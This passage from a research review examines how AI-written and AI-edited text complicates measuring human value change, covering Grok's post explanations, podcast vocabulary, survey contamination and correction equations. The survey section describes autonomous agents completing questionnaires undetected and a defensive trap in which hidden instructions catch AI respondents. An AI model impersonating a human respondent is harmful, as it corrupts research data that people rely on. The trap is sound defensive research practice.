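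The weights may also change when people suspect AI. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 Americans into five-person online discussions and randomly assigned each group to one of four AI writing tools or to none. The topics were cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. All four tools made comments longer and led to more "dislike" reactions. Participants suspected about 14% of the others of using AI in groups without a tool, and 38% to 44% in groups with one.

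If readers trust a post less once they suspect AI, edited posts have less influence than the model assumes. The experiment doesn't show how much less, because it measured engagement and perceived quality rather than changes of opinion. AI comments did make the later conversation worse even among people who weren't using the tool, which is a network effect, though not one on opinions.

### Grok's explanations on X

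AI can also change what a reader sees without editing the post itself. X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, adds context to a user's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature using X's published instructions. They asked Grok to explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life tweets five times each, with three claims per explanation, and had an OpenAI model classify the resulting 1,170 claims.

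For pro-choice tweets, 35% of Grok's claims supported the author's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life tweets, more than half supported the author's side and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated claims about the same tweet, the gap in support was 24 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 38).

The team then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Only the guideline to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" made a clear difference to the bias. It accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and the gap that remained without it was not statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so its effect on this topic would have been hard to foresee.

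This is good evidence that one sentence in a platform's instructions can bias the output, but weaker evidence about what X's users see today, because the tweets date from 2016, cover one topic and reached Grok through a programming interface instead of the live site. In editing tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues, telling the models to preserve the user's meaning did not remove the bias. This suggests that their workshop abstract is too optimistic in describing such biases as easy to control through instructions.

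Unlike an edit, an explanation of this kind leaves the original tweet in the archive as its author wrote it, so a detector would find nothing and a value measure would score the tweet correctly. If the explanation changes readers' minds, the effect appears only later, in posts those readers write themselves. The resulting shift in the record would then be entirely real opinion change, with no altered text to give warning of it.

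Many people consult Grok on X, mostly by asking it questions in public replies. *Asking Grok* (2026) analyses 169,137 such questions and answers. *Fact-check?* (2026) compares Grok with Community Notes, the context that X's users write for misleading posts. Among 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about, 3.3% displayed a note. Grok had answered 30,390 questions about these posts, after a median delay of 59 seconds. AI commentary therefore often appears before a note or without one, but these figures don't measure whether it changes anyone's opinion.

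### LinkedIn removes its post editor

LinkedIn's tool for improving posts was the best-known real example of the editing that Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled. It had run for more than two years when the company announced its removal on 30 July 2026. The replacement proofreads posts without changing the user's voice, according to *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If it works as described, it should shift opinions less, since grammar edits changed texts much less than rewriting did in the previous section's essay experiments.

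The removal could serve as a natural experiment. Under the model, the text-only part of any bias should drop suddenly, and people's opinions should then return slowly. But the change would be hard to interpret. LinkedIn added its button for reporting AI "slop" at the same time, and Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool* mentions an earlier update to reduce the reach of AI-generated posts. People can also still paste their drafts into a chatbot, and nobody outside the company knows which posts went through the old tool.

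### Does the loop happen outside the model?

Experiments support separate parts of the loop. Language models change the stance of posts, writers often accept AI versions of their text, and readers in Röttger and colleagues' study moved slightly further towards the writer's view after reading an AI-assisted paragraph. The later rounds, in which those readers write their own posts and influence others, have not been measured. Wachter and colleagues list among their key findings that small changes in posts "can influence public opinion over time", but their evidence for this comes entirely from the simulations. They call for a large study of users on a real platform.

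Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) ran the closest multi-round experiment, reported in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*. They arranged 25 positions in a grid and gave each a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose one and revised it. The participants were all human, all Grok, or half of each.

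The mixed network ended with the least disagreement. The variance of its opinions (scored as −1, 0 or 1) was 0.20, compared with 0.45 for the human network and an average of 0.36 for the Grok networks. Statements rejecting the claim disappeared from the mixed network, as would happen if opinions were all pushed in the same direction. But the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each, and the Grok results varied a lot between runs, so chance could explain the difference.

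The design also can't show that anybody changed their mind. Participants had to pick the answer the group would most likely agree with, not the one they believed, and each person took part only once. Grok was a participant with its own statements, not an editor of other people's. The experiment shows how text can converge in a mixed network, but it didn't measure the opinions of the people in it.

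Field experiments with news feeds give reason to expect small effects. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a Facebook study that reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources. The researchers had predicted that this would make attitudes less polarised, but it did not. If changing which sources people see has so little effect, slightly changing the wording of posts may have even less. But the AI systems in the model push everyone in the same direction for as long as people use them, and a time-limited experiment could miss a slow drift.

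The tools for a better test exist. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a custom browser extension that rearranges people's real feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit and can add content to them. It randomly assigned users to different versions of the extension, and 9,386 people kept it for at least a week. A similar extension could show some consenting users AI-edited versions of their contacts' posts. Researchers could then compare these users' survey answers and unaided posts with those of a control group.

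Randomising individuals would measure only the first round, because a participant's contacts would mostly see unedited posts. To measure amplification, researchers would have to assign whole groups of connected users to the same version, which takes far more participants or the platform's cooperation. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms to study "systemic risks", but Tsirtsis and colleagues think it is unclear whether biased editing would legally count as one.

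## Speech and surveys: records that might escape AI writing

The field experiment proposed in the previous section would use people's survey answers to check whether AI-edited posts had changed their minds. This works only if people answer the survey themselves. Besides surveys, the other record that might serve as a check on written text is unscripted speech, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation.

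### Marker words in podcasts

*Model Misalignment and Language Change*, which found the moderate rise in marker words mentioned earlier, covers 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts, most of them about science and technology. The researchers chose these subjects because the speakers were likely to have come across AI text. From each podcast, they took equal numbers of episodes from before 2022 (mostly 2019 to 2021) and from 2023 to 2025, skipping 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. The transcripts contain about 22 million words.

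The researchers searched for 34 words that had become much more common in writing after ChatGPT. Fourteen of them never came up, including "commendable" and "underscore". Of the other 20, 14 became more common and six less common. These are some of them:

| Word | Uses per million words, before 2022 | After 2022 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| boast | 0.8 | 2.0 | Yes |
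| delve | 2.9 | 4.3 | No |
| align | 18.8 | 25.6 | Yes |
| significant | 39.7 | 46.6 | Yes |
| realm | 22.3 | 18.3 | Yes |
| crucial | 19.1 | 14.4 | Yes |

The 20 words became about 23% more common on a weighted average. For comparison, the researchers tracked 87 words with similar meanings, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". Of these, 42 became more common and 45 became less common, and their average rise of about 3% could be due to chance. If podcast guests had just started to speak more formally, we would expect the comparison words to have become more common too.

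Some of the counts are tiny. "Surpass" went from about 15 uses to about 41, and one guest discussing when AI will surpass humans could account for several of those. The researchers suspect that "align" rose because people now talk more about aligning AI with human values. Lex Fridman's podcast, which often covers AI, supplied 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so the topics may have shifted too. But the overall rise doesn't depend on a few heavily weighted words. If each of the 20 words counts equally, the average rise is about 25% (p ≈ 0.02).

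A more serious objection is that many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Language models may have picked up a trend and amplified it, or the words might have spread without them. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison of two periods can't show which happened.

### What would "delve" have done without ChatGPT?

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tried to estimate how the use of each word would have changed without ChatGPT. The latest version covers English-language podcasts from January 2017 to April 2026. They began with 1.4 million episodes and kept the 824,634 that sounded unscripted. Each episode needed at least two speakers who took turns and had to pass a classifier trained on 399 episodes that people had rated for spontaneity. The raters listened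 for signs such as "um", repetitions and self-corrections. The classifier is about 90% accurate, so some scripted episodes probably remain.

To find the words that ChatGPT prefers, the team had OpenAI models polish human texts, nearly all of them from before ChatGPT, and compared how many texts contained each word before and after. They then used a method called synthetic control. For "delve", it works like this:

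1. Calculate the share of episodes that contain "delve" in each month.
2. Choose 100 words that the models neither favour nor avoid, and whose use followed a similar path in the six years before ChatGPT. Leave out words close to "delve" in meaning, since people might say "delve" instead of "explore".
3. Find the weighted average of these words that best matches "delve" before the release.
4. Continue this average after the release, as an estimate of how "delve" would have developed without ChatGPT.
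5. Repeat the procedure with each of the 100 other words in place of "delve", to see how large a gap arises by chance.

In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% interval 22% to 63%). None of the 100 other words differed as much from its own estimate. The gap was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, but only 9% in a sample from all categories. In sports podcasts, use of "delve" was 7% below the estimate. This is roughly what we would expect if the word spread from people who read a lot of AI text, although the smaller gaps could be noise.

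The rise then reversed, and in the last six months of data "delve" was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the sample from all categories. By then "delve" had become famous as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had stopped overusing it. When GPT-3.5 Turbo polished abstracts, the odds that they contained the word rose about 380-fold, while abstracts polished by GPT-5 were slightly less likely to contain it than the human originals. But other words that the early models overused, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed above their estimates.

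#### How large is the effect?

Yakura and colleagues applied the method to 3,535 words. Of the 36 that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common after its release, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly. Taking each word at its highest point, the team reports that the typical word in this group was about 50% above its estimate. But the average change in growth was about 7% a year, which adds up to about 11% over the first 18 months.

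They also tested whether use of the words was already accelerating before ChatGPT's release. They repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release, each at least 18 months before it. The average change in growth was close to zero at these dates and rose at the actual release. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of two periods, which would also show an increase for a word that was already rising steadily.

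The paper's conclusion that the shift is specific to the launch date is a little too strong. The change in growth was largest when the team set the date to September 2023, ten months after the release. This fits a gradual spread through 2023, as more people used chatbots and read AI text, but other changes in technology podcasts that year could also explain it. The podcasts discussed AI more, and words such as "gpu" and "vector" became more common with the topic. Yakura and colleagues reply that "delve" and "boast" have no obvious connection to AI as a subject.

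### Picking up words from a chatbot

The same team ran an experiment to test whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot. In it, 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used GPT-4o. The chatbot described pictures in writing, and the team had secretly told it which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" or "cup". After each guess, participants described the correct picture aloud. They used a word 61% of the time when the chatbot had used it, and 17% when the chatbot had used its synonym.

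After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Because the synonym each person saw was chosen at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. Only 15 of the 496 participants said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

It's less clear how long the effect lasts, because everything took place in one session. The instructions may also have encouraged people to stick to the chatbot's words. People had to describe the new pictures for a future player of the same game, so it made sense to reuse terms that had just worked.

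People copy words from other people in much the same way, and the effect in the experiment is about as large as in studies of human conversation. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, compared real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages with conversations between people and found that users adapt their style to the model about as much as they would to another person. Chatbots can therefore change a language through ordinary copying. People who copy each other pick up many different habits, but hundreds of millions of people talk to a handful of models that all prefer similar words.

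The podcast studies cover only English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-associated words have become more common in news writing, while matched comparison words have not. But journalists can use a model to write articles, so the increase isn't evidence of imitation in the way that an increase in unscripted speech is.

### Not all speech is spontaneous

Much of the speech in public archives began as a written text. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues found that words such as "significant" had become more common in about 1,000 talks at machine-learning conferences. Yakura and colleagues found a similar rise in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Neither result shows that speakers are imitating AI. Talks, like papers, may contain AI-written text, because a researcher may be reading out notes that a model wrote.

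Parliamentary speeches also show signs of AI writing. A Labour member of the British Parliament told PoliticsHome that many of his colleagues use tools like ChatGPT to draft speeches, and that the phrase "I rise to speak" is a sign of this. PoliticsHome counted 601 uses of the phrase across both houses by that point in the year, compared with 131 in the first eight months of 2024 and 227 in the same period of 2023. The 2024 figure is a poor baseline because Parliament did not sit for several weeks around that year's general election. The latest count is still more than two and a half times the 2023 figure, but the election also brought in many new members, who may prefer formal openings with or without AI.

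Removing scripted speech leaves the speech that is safest from AI, but that speech may reveal the least about some of the values researchers want to track. In an early round of data collection, Yakura and colleagues found that only 16% of religion and spirituality podcasts contained enough back-and-forth to count as conversation, compared with 41% for science and technology and at least 60% for most other categories, so they dropped religion from the study. Sermons and religious talks are among the richest sources of moral language, but a preacher usually speaks alone and often from notes.

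### A borrowed word is not a borrowed value

None of these studies measured values, and switching from "explore" to "delve" is not a change of opinion. The experiment used words like "mug" and "cup" because they mean the same thing. Yakura and colleagues ask whether more important associations could spread the same way, but they don't test it. The best evidence that AI changes views comes from experiments such as those of Jakesch and colleagues, in which an assistant argued for one side.

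Imitation could still distort a value measure that counts words. Wheeler and colleagues, who studied books, scored each word as a percentage of its own peak frequency, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. If the use of 50 moral words were stable until five of them rose by 44%, as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts, the list's score would go up by about three points without anyone caring more about morality. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking whether language models overuse any of the words on their list.

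The speech results are mildly reassuring about estimates of the AI share of written text. If people who write unaided pick up marker words at about the same rate as speakers, the human baseline in those estimates is somewhat too low. But marker words rose much less in speech than in writing, which suggests that direct use of AI tools caused most of the spikes in writing. The comparison is rough, because formal words like "delve" come more naturally in writing, and people may imitate them more readily there.

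### Why a questionnaire seems to avoid the problem

A survey can ask people directly what they value. Most questions in large value surveys are closed, meaning people choose an answer from a list or scale. A model therefore can't make an answer such as "7 out of 10" sound more confident. Each person also answers only once, and the survey can repeat the same question for decades.

But most of these advantages disappear if a model helps to answer the questions. Rilla and colleagues, discussed in the first section, describe three kinds of "LLM pollution". In "partial mediation", a model helps people with wording or translation. In "full delegation", an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, completes the whole study. "Spillover" is a change in the behaviour of people who answer without AI.

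Partial mediation mainly affects open-ended questions, which researchers ask because a fixed list of answers may leave out what matters most to people. Researchers usually score or sort the text of the answers to compare them, so a model's wording causes the same kind of errors as it does in posts. Full delegation also affects closed questions. Spillover can undermine efforts to prevent the other two, because a survey full of warnings about AI may make people more suspicious or guarded in their answers.

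### How many participants use AI

Estimates of AI use vary widely, partly because they count different things. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites two of the best known. In a study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of participants on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies, said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30–40% of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, used models to produce text. In later work by Veselovsky's group, up to 24% of workers used a model even after the researchers had asked them not to.

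The 34% is a share of people, not of answers, so someone who has used AI for one question counts the same as someone who uses it every time. People may also hide their use. Both studies found that answers written with AI are more alike than answers written without it, so a researcher who collects them will underestimate how much people disagree.

Xu and Malkin (2026) report the most recent figures in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They ran a series of surveys with 250 participants in total and identified AI-assisted answers from their characteristics. The rate ranged from less than 10% on Prolific to more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for crowdwork. These percentages are imprecise because the team divided the participants between several platforms and survey designs. If five out of 50 people in a group use AI, for example, the true rate could be from about 3% to 22%. Even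 so, sampling error can't explain the gap between the two platforms.

Rates on a single platform can also differ between studies. In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers were obviously AI-generated, such as abstract summaries of all the instructions. But people also copy and paste for other reasons, so the 45% isn't an estimate of AI use. In the main study, the team blocked copying and pasting, and only 4.7% of participants tried to do either. That isn't an estimate of AI use either, because participants could have retyped an answer from another window.

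#### What researchers notice

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, perhaps because they had run more studies. Both figures depend on what researchers notice, so they don't measure how common AI answers are.

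The most common clues were a writing style that sounded like AI and unusually fast answers, each named by 28 of the 44. Style is a subjective clue, and careless people can also answer fast. Only five of the 44 had used a detector. After finding suspicious answers, 57% excluded them and 14% kept them without special treatment. Two teams running the same survey could therefore publish different results because one excluded more answers.

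Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey too.

### Respondents that are not people

A model that completes the whole questionnaire is a bigger threat to value surveys, because their closed questions don't protect against it. According to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Sean Westwood built and tested a program that takes surveys by itself. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response". Velutharambath and colleagues cite his work as evidence that AI answers can pass the standard quality checks.

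Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that AI does pose challenges for surveys, but that Westwood overstates them and mixes up different risks. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the reputation of online surveys. Companies that sell protection against AI have an interest too. *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), from the survey company Verasight, agrees that agents are almost impossible to detect and give different answers from people, then presents a set of solutions.

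Westwood's test shows that an agent can complete a survey unnoticed, but not how often this happens. Xu and Malkin looked for browser agents among their 250 participants and found none. If their tests would have caught every agent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The result provides little evidence about agents that their tests couldn't detect. Agents are also becoming easier to use, and Rilla and colleagues point out that some browsers now have one built in.

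A small share of agents would hardly affect an average, but it could badly distort the results for a rare opinion. If 2% of respondents are agents and their score differs from the human score by 30 points, the average moves by 0.6 points. Now suppose a survey has 980 human respondents and 20 agents. About 20 of the people hold some extreme view, and half of the agents choose it at random. A third of the respondents recorded as holding that view would then be agents, so a study of how this group thinks would partly describe a language model.

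### Comparing the remedies

Rilla and colleagues list ten kinds of measure and find a weakness in each. The table compares the main ways to keep AI out of survey answers:

| Remedy | Main costs | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Interview in person | An interviewer's time and travel for every respondent; some people won't reveal embarrassing views to a stranger | Views that people have taken over from AI |
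| Interview by telephone or video | An interviewer's time for every respondent; recordings raise privacy concerns | People who read answers from a screen |
| Probability panel | Finding and persuading people chosen at random, instead of accepting volunteers | Members who use AI when they answer at home |
| Recorded typing | Little money, but participants give up some privacy | People who retype AI text; agents that imitate human typing |
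| Blocked copying and pasting | Little money, but it annoys people who draft their answers elsewhere | People who retype AI text; agents that type |
| Hidden instructions that only an AI system would read | Little money, but they need regular updates | Agents that recognise the trap |

In-person interviews come closest to keeping AI out of the answers, because the interviewer can see that a person is present and isn't consulting a phone. But each interview adds to the cost, whereas an online survey of 10,000 people needs little more staff time than one of 1,000. Telephone interviews avoid the travel, but the interviewer can't see the respondent's screen. It should at least be easier to notice when someone is reading an answer aloud. The classifier that Yakura and colleagues trained to recognise spontaneous speech might help, although nobody seems to have tried it on surveys.

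For a probability panel, a survey organisation picks people at random from the population and invites them to answer surveys regularly. Nobody can volunteer, so an operator can't sign up a hundred agents to earn money. Members also can't easily make a living by answering as many surveys as possible, so they have less reason than crowdworkers to save time by using a model. The gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk suggests that the source of the participants matters at least as much as any trick in the questionnaire. But random selection only controls who is invited. Members who answer online can still ask a chatbot to word their answers, or give the whole survey to an agent.

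Xu and Malkin recommend that researchers record keystrokes. People who compose an answer pause, go back and correct themselves, whereas pasted text appears all at once. Someone who copies an answer from another screen may type steadily with few changes, but so may someone who drafted it on paper. Keystrokes provide no evidence on closed questions, which respondents answer by clicking. Researchers can track mouse movements for those questions, but agents may learn to imitate these too.

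Using several simple checks together catches more suspect responses than using one, but some still get through. In the main study by Rilla and colleagues, 2.7% of participants got a low score on a hidden test for automated behaviour, and 1.6%, or 16 people, included the word "hazelnut" in an answer, following an instruction in white text that a person wouldn't normally see. Only two of those 16 had also failed the hidden test, so the checks mostly caught different people. The team still received identical nonsensical answers from several participants who had passed every check.

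Warnings are the most popular precaution, but it's hard to tell how well they work. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 31 of the 44 researchers who had seen AI answers had taken precautions, and two-thirds of those 31 had warned participants not to use AI. They might have seen many more AI answers without the warnings, but a warning may also give some participants the idea of using AI.

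Xu and Malkin found that such measures reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the quality of the data. One possible reason is that people who can't paste an AI answer write a short, careless one instead. That change doesn't help many studies, but it may help research on values, because a person's clumsy sentence is still evidence of what they think, while a model's polished paragraph may not be.

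These remedies, like deleting AI text from a collection, cannot remove the influence AI has already had on people. Someone whose views shifted after months of writing with an AI assistant will express the new views in a face-to-face interview too.

Changing a survey's method also makes its results harder to compare with earlier years. People tend to answer an interviewer differently from a web form, especially on sensitive moral questions. If a survey moves from the web to the telephone to keep AI out, a jump in support for some value that year may come from the switch. The organisers can measure this effect by randomly assigning respondents to the old or the new method for a year or two, but they would have to pay for both. The longer they wait, the harder the comparison is to interpret, because the gap between the methods will increasingly include the effect of AI on the web answers.

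## Can human value change still be isolated?

The organisers of a survey can run an old and a new method side by side and measure the difference. Nobody has that kind of overlap for posts, papers or web pages, because no parallel record exists of what the same people would have written without AI. To recover human value change from a mixed record, a researcher has to know the AI share and how AI affects the value score, and needs some human record to check the result against. The cases in the earlier sections differ in how much of this they provide:

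| Record | Do we know the AI share? | Do we know AI's effect on the value score? | Is there a human record to check against? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | Roughly, for papers with any AI text, but not for generated and edited text separately | No, only its effect on word frequencies | Papers from before ChatGPT |
| Web pages | Roughly, at about 24% | No, only that AI sites sound more positive than others | Crawls from before 2022 |
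| Social media posts | For some platforms, mostly for longer posts | For a few models and topics, from tests on old texts | Posts from before ChatGPT |
| ICLR reviews | From about 5% to a little over 20% for fully AI-generated reviews | Partly, but reviewers who use AI may differ from the rest | Apparently human reviews of the same papers |
| Writing experiments | Yes | Yes, for the tasks and models tested | The same writer's unaided text |
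| Unscripted podcasts | No, but probably low | No | Episodes from before ChatGPT |
| Online surveys | From under 10% to over 80%, depending on the platform | No | Interviews in person |

Only the writing experiments provide all three, and they can't show how a population changes over the years. Their results are also hard to apply to the other rows. For example, the shift in readers' impressions in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues was about half as large when the writer supplied a full draft, and nobody knows how many people on LinkedIn supply one.

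### Solving for the human score

The mixing equation from the first section, M = (1 − s)H + sA, gives the measured score M as a blend of the human score H and the AI score A. Solving it for H gives

H = (M − sA)/(1 − s)

If a researcher measures 45% support for some value and knows that the AI share s is 25% and that A is 60%, human support is (45 − 15)/0.75 = 40%. But estimates of s and A are usually ranges. Suppose that s could be anything from 15% to 35%, and A anything from 50% to 70%. The extremes give these values for human support:

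| | A = 50% | A = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| s = 15% | 44.1% | 40.6% |
| s = 35% | 42.3% | 31.5% |

If human support was 40% before language models, it may have risen by about four points or fallen by more than eight, so we can't tell the direction of the change. Collecting ten times as many posts wouldn't help, because it would only make M more precise. The ranges in this example aren't unusually wide, since estimates of the web's AI share in 2025 and 2026 run from 10% to about 50%.

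An error in A affects H more as the AI share grows, because the formula multiplies it by s/(1 − s). At the web's estimated share of 24%, the multiplier is about 0.3, so a five-point error in A moves H by about 1.6 points. At 89%, the estimate for biomedical papers in December 2025, the multiplier is about 8, and the same error moves H by 40 points. Errors in s also have a larger effect as s grows. If human and AI scores are 20 points apart, a one-percentage-point error in s moves H by about 0.3 points when s is 25%, and by nearly two points when it is 89%.

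The multiplier of 8 would apply only if models had written 89% of the papers outright. The estimate by Holzwarth and colleagues also counts papers in which a model reworded a few sentences, and for those the editing equation fits better. Suppose that models edited a share e of the texts, and that each edit keeps a weight m on the author's opinion and pulls the text towards a neutral point ν. If the people who use AI hold the same views on average as those who don't, then

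H = (M − e(1 − m)ν)/(1 − e(1 − m))

This is the solved mixing equation with e(1 − m) replacing s and ν replacing A. If e is 89% and m is 0.9, the effective AI share is 8.9%, and the multiplier falls from 8 to 0.1. If m is 0.5, the effective share is 44.5% and the multiplier is 0.8.

If the measured score is 45% and ν is 60%, human support would be 43.5% with light editing and 33.0% with heavy editing. For scientific papers, it would therefore be more useful to learn how heavily models edit than whether the AI share is 85% or 89%. Word counts can't show how heavily a model edited, because a marker word shows up whether the model changed the author's opinion or only the phrasing.

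### Bounds when the AI score is unknown

A researcher with no estimate of A can still work out the range in which H must lie. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the problem of splitting a mixture into its parts to 1953, when the sociologists Duncan and Davis used a numerical example to show that it has a range of answers.

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, worked out the range of possible values when some records are wrong and it isn't known which. Their method needs an upper limit on the share of wrong records, and that limit must come from outside the data. Without it, the mixture model is "a formalism without content" (*Skip sequencing*, 2008).

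Suppose that 45% of posts support some value and that at most 24% of posts come from a model. Human support is lowest if every AI post supports the value, and highest if none does:

- lowest: (45 − 24)/76 = 27.6%
- highest: 45/76 = 59.2%

This range describes only the people who still write their own posts. The range for the whole population, including people whose posts a model wrote, is wider because we know nothing about what those people would have written themselves. Support could be as low as 45 − 24 = 21% or as high as 45 + 24 = 69%.

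Horowitz and Manski call data "contaminated" if the errors are unrelated to the correct values, and "corrupted" if they may be related. Here, the data are contaminated if people who have AI write for them hold the same views as everyone else, and the narrower range then applies to the whole population. If their views differ, the data are corrupted and only the wider range is reliable.

These are worst cases, and few people would believe that AI posts always or never support a value. But they show how much a precise answer depends on assumptions. With a measured score of 45%, both ranges run from 0 to 100% once the AI share could be as high as 55%, so the data alone can't rule out any level of human support. Horowitz and Manski recommend reporting the range instead of a single best guess.

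Researchers could narrow the range by verifying some of the records. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) cites several later papers extending the method to data that researchers can partly verify. This would require a sample of posts by people who had recorded how they wrote them.

### Deleting the flagged texts

Deleting everything an AI-text detector flags and measuring the rest would not isolate human value change, for two reasons. A better detector would address only one of them.

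The first problem is the AI text that the detector misses. Suppose 25% of texts are AI-written, and the detector catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. After the flagged texts are removed, 9% of the remaining texts are still AI-written. If support is 40% in the human texts and 60% in the AI texts, it is 41.8% in the cleaned collection. Cleaning helps much less with short posts. With the error rates that Janga and Zhan measured for Binoculars on texts of 50 tokens, the AI share would fall only from 25% to 21%.

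Removing AI-written text would leave an unrepresentative set of authors even if the detector were perfect. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of papers from the rest of the world contained AI text in 2025. If a collection had equal numbers of papers from the two groups, deleting every paper with AI text would leave 63% of the first group and 28% of the second, so the English-speaking countries would supply 69% of the remaining papers. If 50% of authors in the first group and 30% in the second express some value, the average would rise from 40% to almost 44% although nobody had changed their mind.

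In this example, the researcher could fix this by giving each group its old weight. But weighting works only for differences recorded in the data. A researcher can look up whether a peer review was submitted close to the deadline, but not how patient the reviewer was. Weighting also fails if some kinds of people stop writing without AI altogether, because there are then no unassisted texts from them to weight.

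### When the classifier reads AI text differently

So far we have assumed that a value classifier's score means the same thing for a human text as for an AI text. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, give a reason to doubt this. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different languages, and had each one translated into all 14 languages. People recruited on Prolific wrote 588 short morals, three for each story in each language. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 392.

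The same two models then labelled every moral with any of Schwartz's ten values that it expressed. This is the share of morals in which they found none:

| Labelling model | Human morals | AI morals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

Part of the gap is probably real. One person summed up a Korean story as "Fate always finds you", which doesn't fit any of the ten values well. GPT-4o's morals for the same story included "Self-sacrifice can bring great love", which fits benevolence closely. Wu and Piper suggest that the models favour widely shared moral themes. The models named common values such as security and benevolence more often than people did, and rarer ones such as power and hedonism less often.

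But for the same texts, the gap between human and AI morals is 33 points when GPT-4o labels them and 5 points when Gemini does. A − H therefore depends partly on the labelling model. If AI wrote a quarter of the morals in a collection, the measured share expressing some value would rise by about 8 points with GPT-4o and about 1 point with Gemini. The study can't show which is closer to the truth, because no people labelled the morals, and Wu and Piper warn against treating the models' labels as correct answers.

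To keep AI text out of their human sample, Wu and Piper asked participants not to use AI, then discarded about 12% of the morals because they closely resembled the models' output, and collected replacements. They acknowledge that this may have biased the sample towards morals that don't sound like AI. But that bias can't explain the whole gap under GPT-4o. Even if every discarded moral expressed a value and every replacement expressed none, about 24% of the original human morals would have expressed none, still far above 2.6%.

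For fully AI-generated text, measuring A with the same classifier as M is a partial remedy. Any misreading of AI prose then affects both measurements, and solving the equation removes it. This requires a sample of AI texts that resembles those in the record, so the choice of model and prompt matters again. The remedy doesn't work for edited text, where the classifier may misjudge a human opinion because a model phrased it. To test for that, people would have to compare drafts with their edited versions and pick out the pairs that express the same opinion. A sound classifier should score both texts in each of these pairs the same.

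Few published studies include checks that would detect the problem. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used language models to measure social concepts, in 50 tasks. For eight of the tasks, the papers reported no validation. For 28 of the other 42, they checked only one aspect of validity, usually agreement with another set of labels. Such a check provides little information about AI text if the labelled sample contains none.

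### Two different questions

"Human value change" can mean a change in the values people now hold, or the change that would have happened without AI. In the network example from the section on edited posts, the posts showed an average opinion of 0.581, the people who wrote them held 0.557, and without AI they would have held 0.50. The 0.557 is enough to describe what the public thinks today, but measuring what AI has done to public opinion also requires the 0.50.

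The second figure, which leaves out AI's influence, matters because it shows how much of the change AI caused. It isn't more authentic than the first, since television and schools changed people's values too, and we don't usually subtract their influence before asking what people believe. Most of the available research designs can at best recover the values people now hold.

#### Archives from before 2022

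Old texts give a human score that hardly depends on any estimate of AI use. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (Milička, 2024) compares them to low-background steel, which laboratories salvage from ships that sank before nuclear tests contaminated the air. Milička would accept texts from before 2020 if they are stored where nobody can alter them, but translations only from before about 2010, because later ones may be machine-made.

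*When Detection Fails* (2025) applies a similar rule. To get human texts for testing detectors, it used 11,000 tweets from before March 2022 on divisive topics such as abortion and Brexit. The tweets came from collections that academics had built before the platform began charging for research access.

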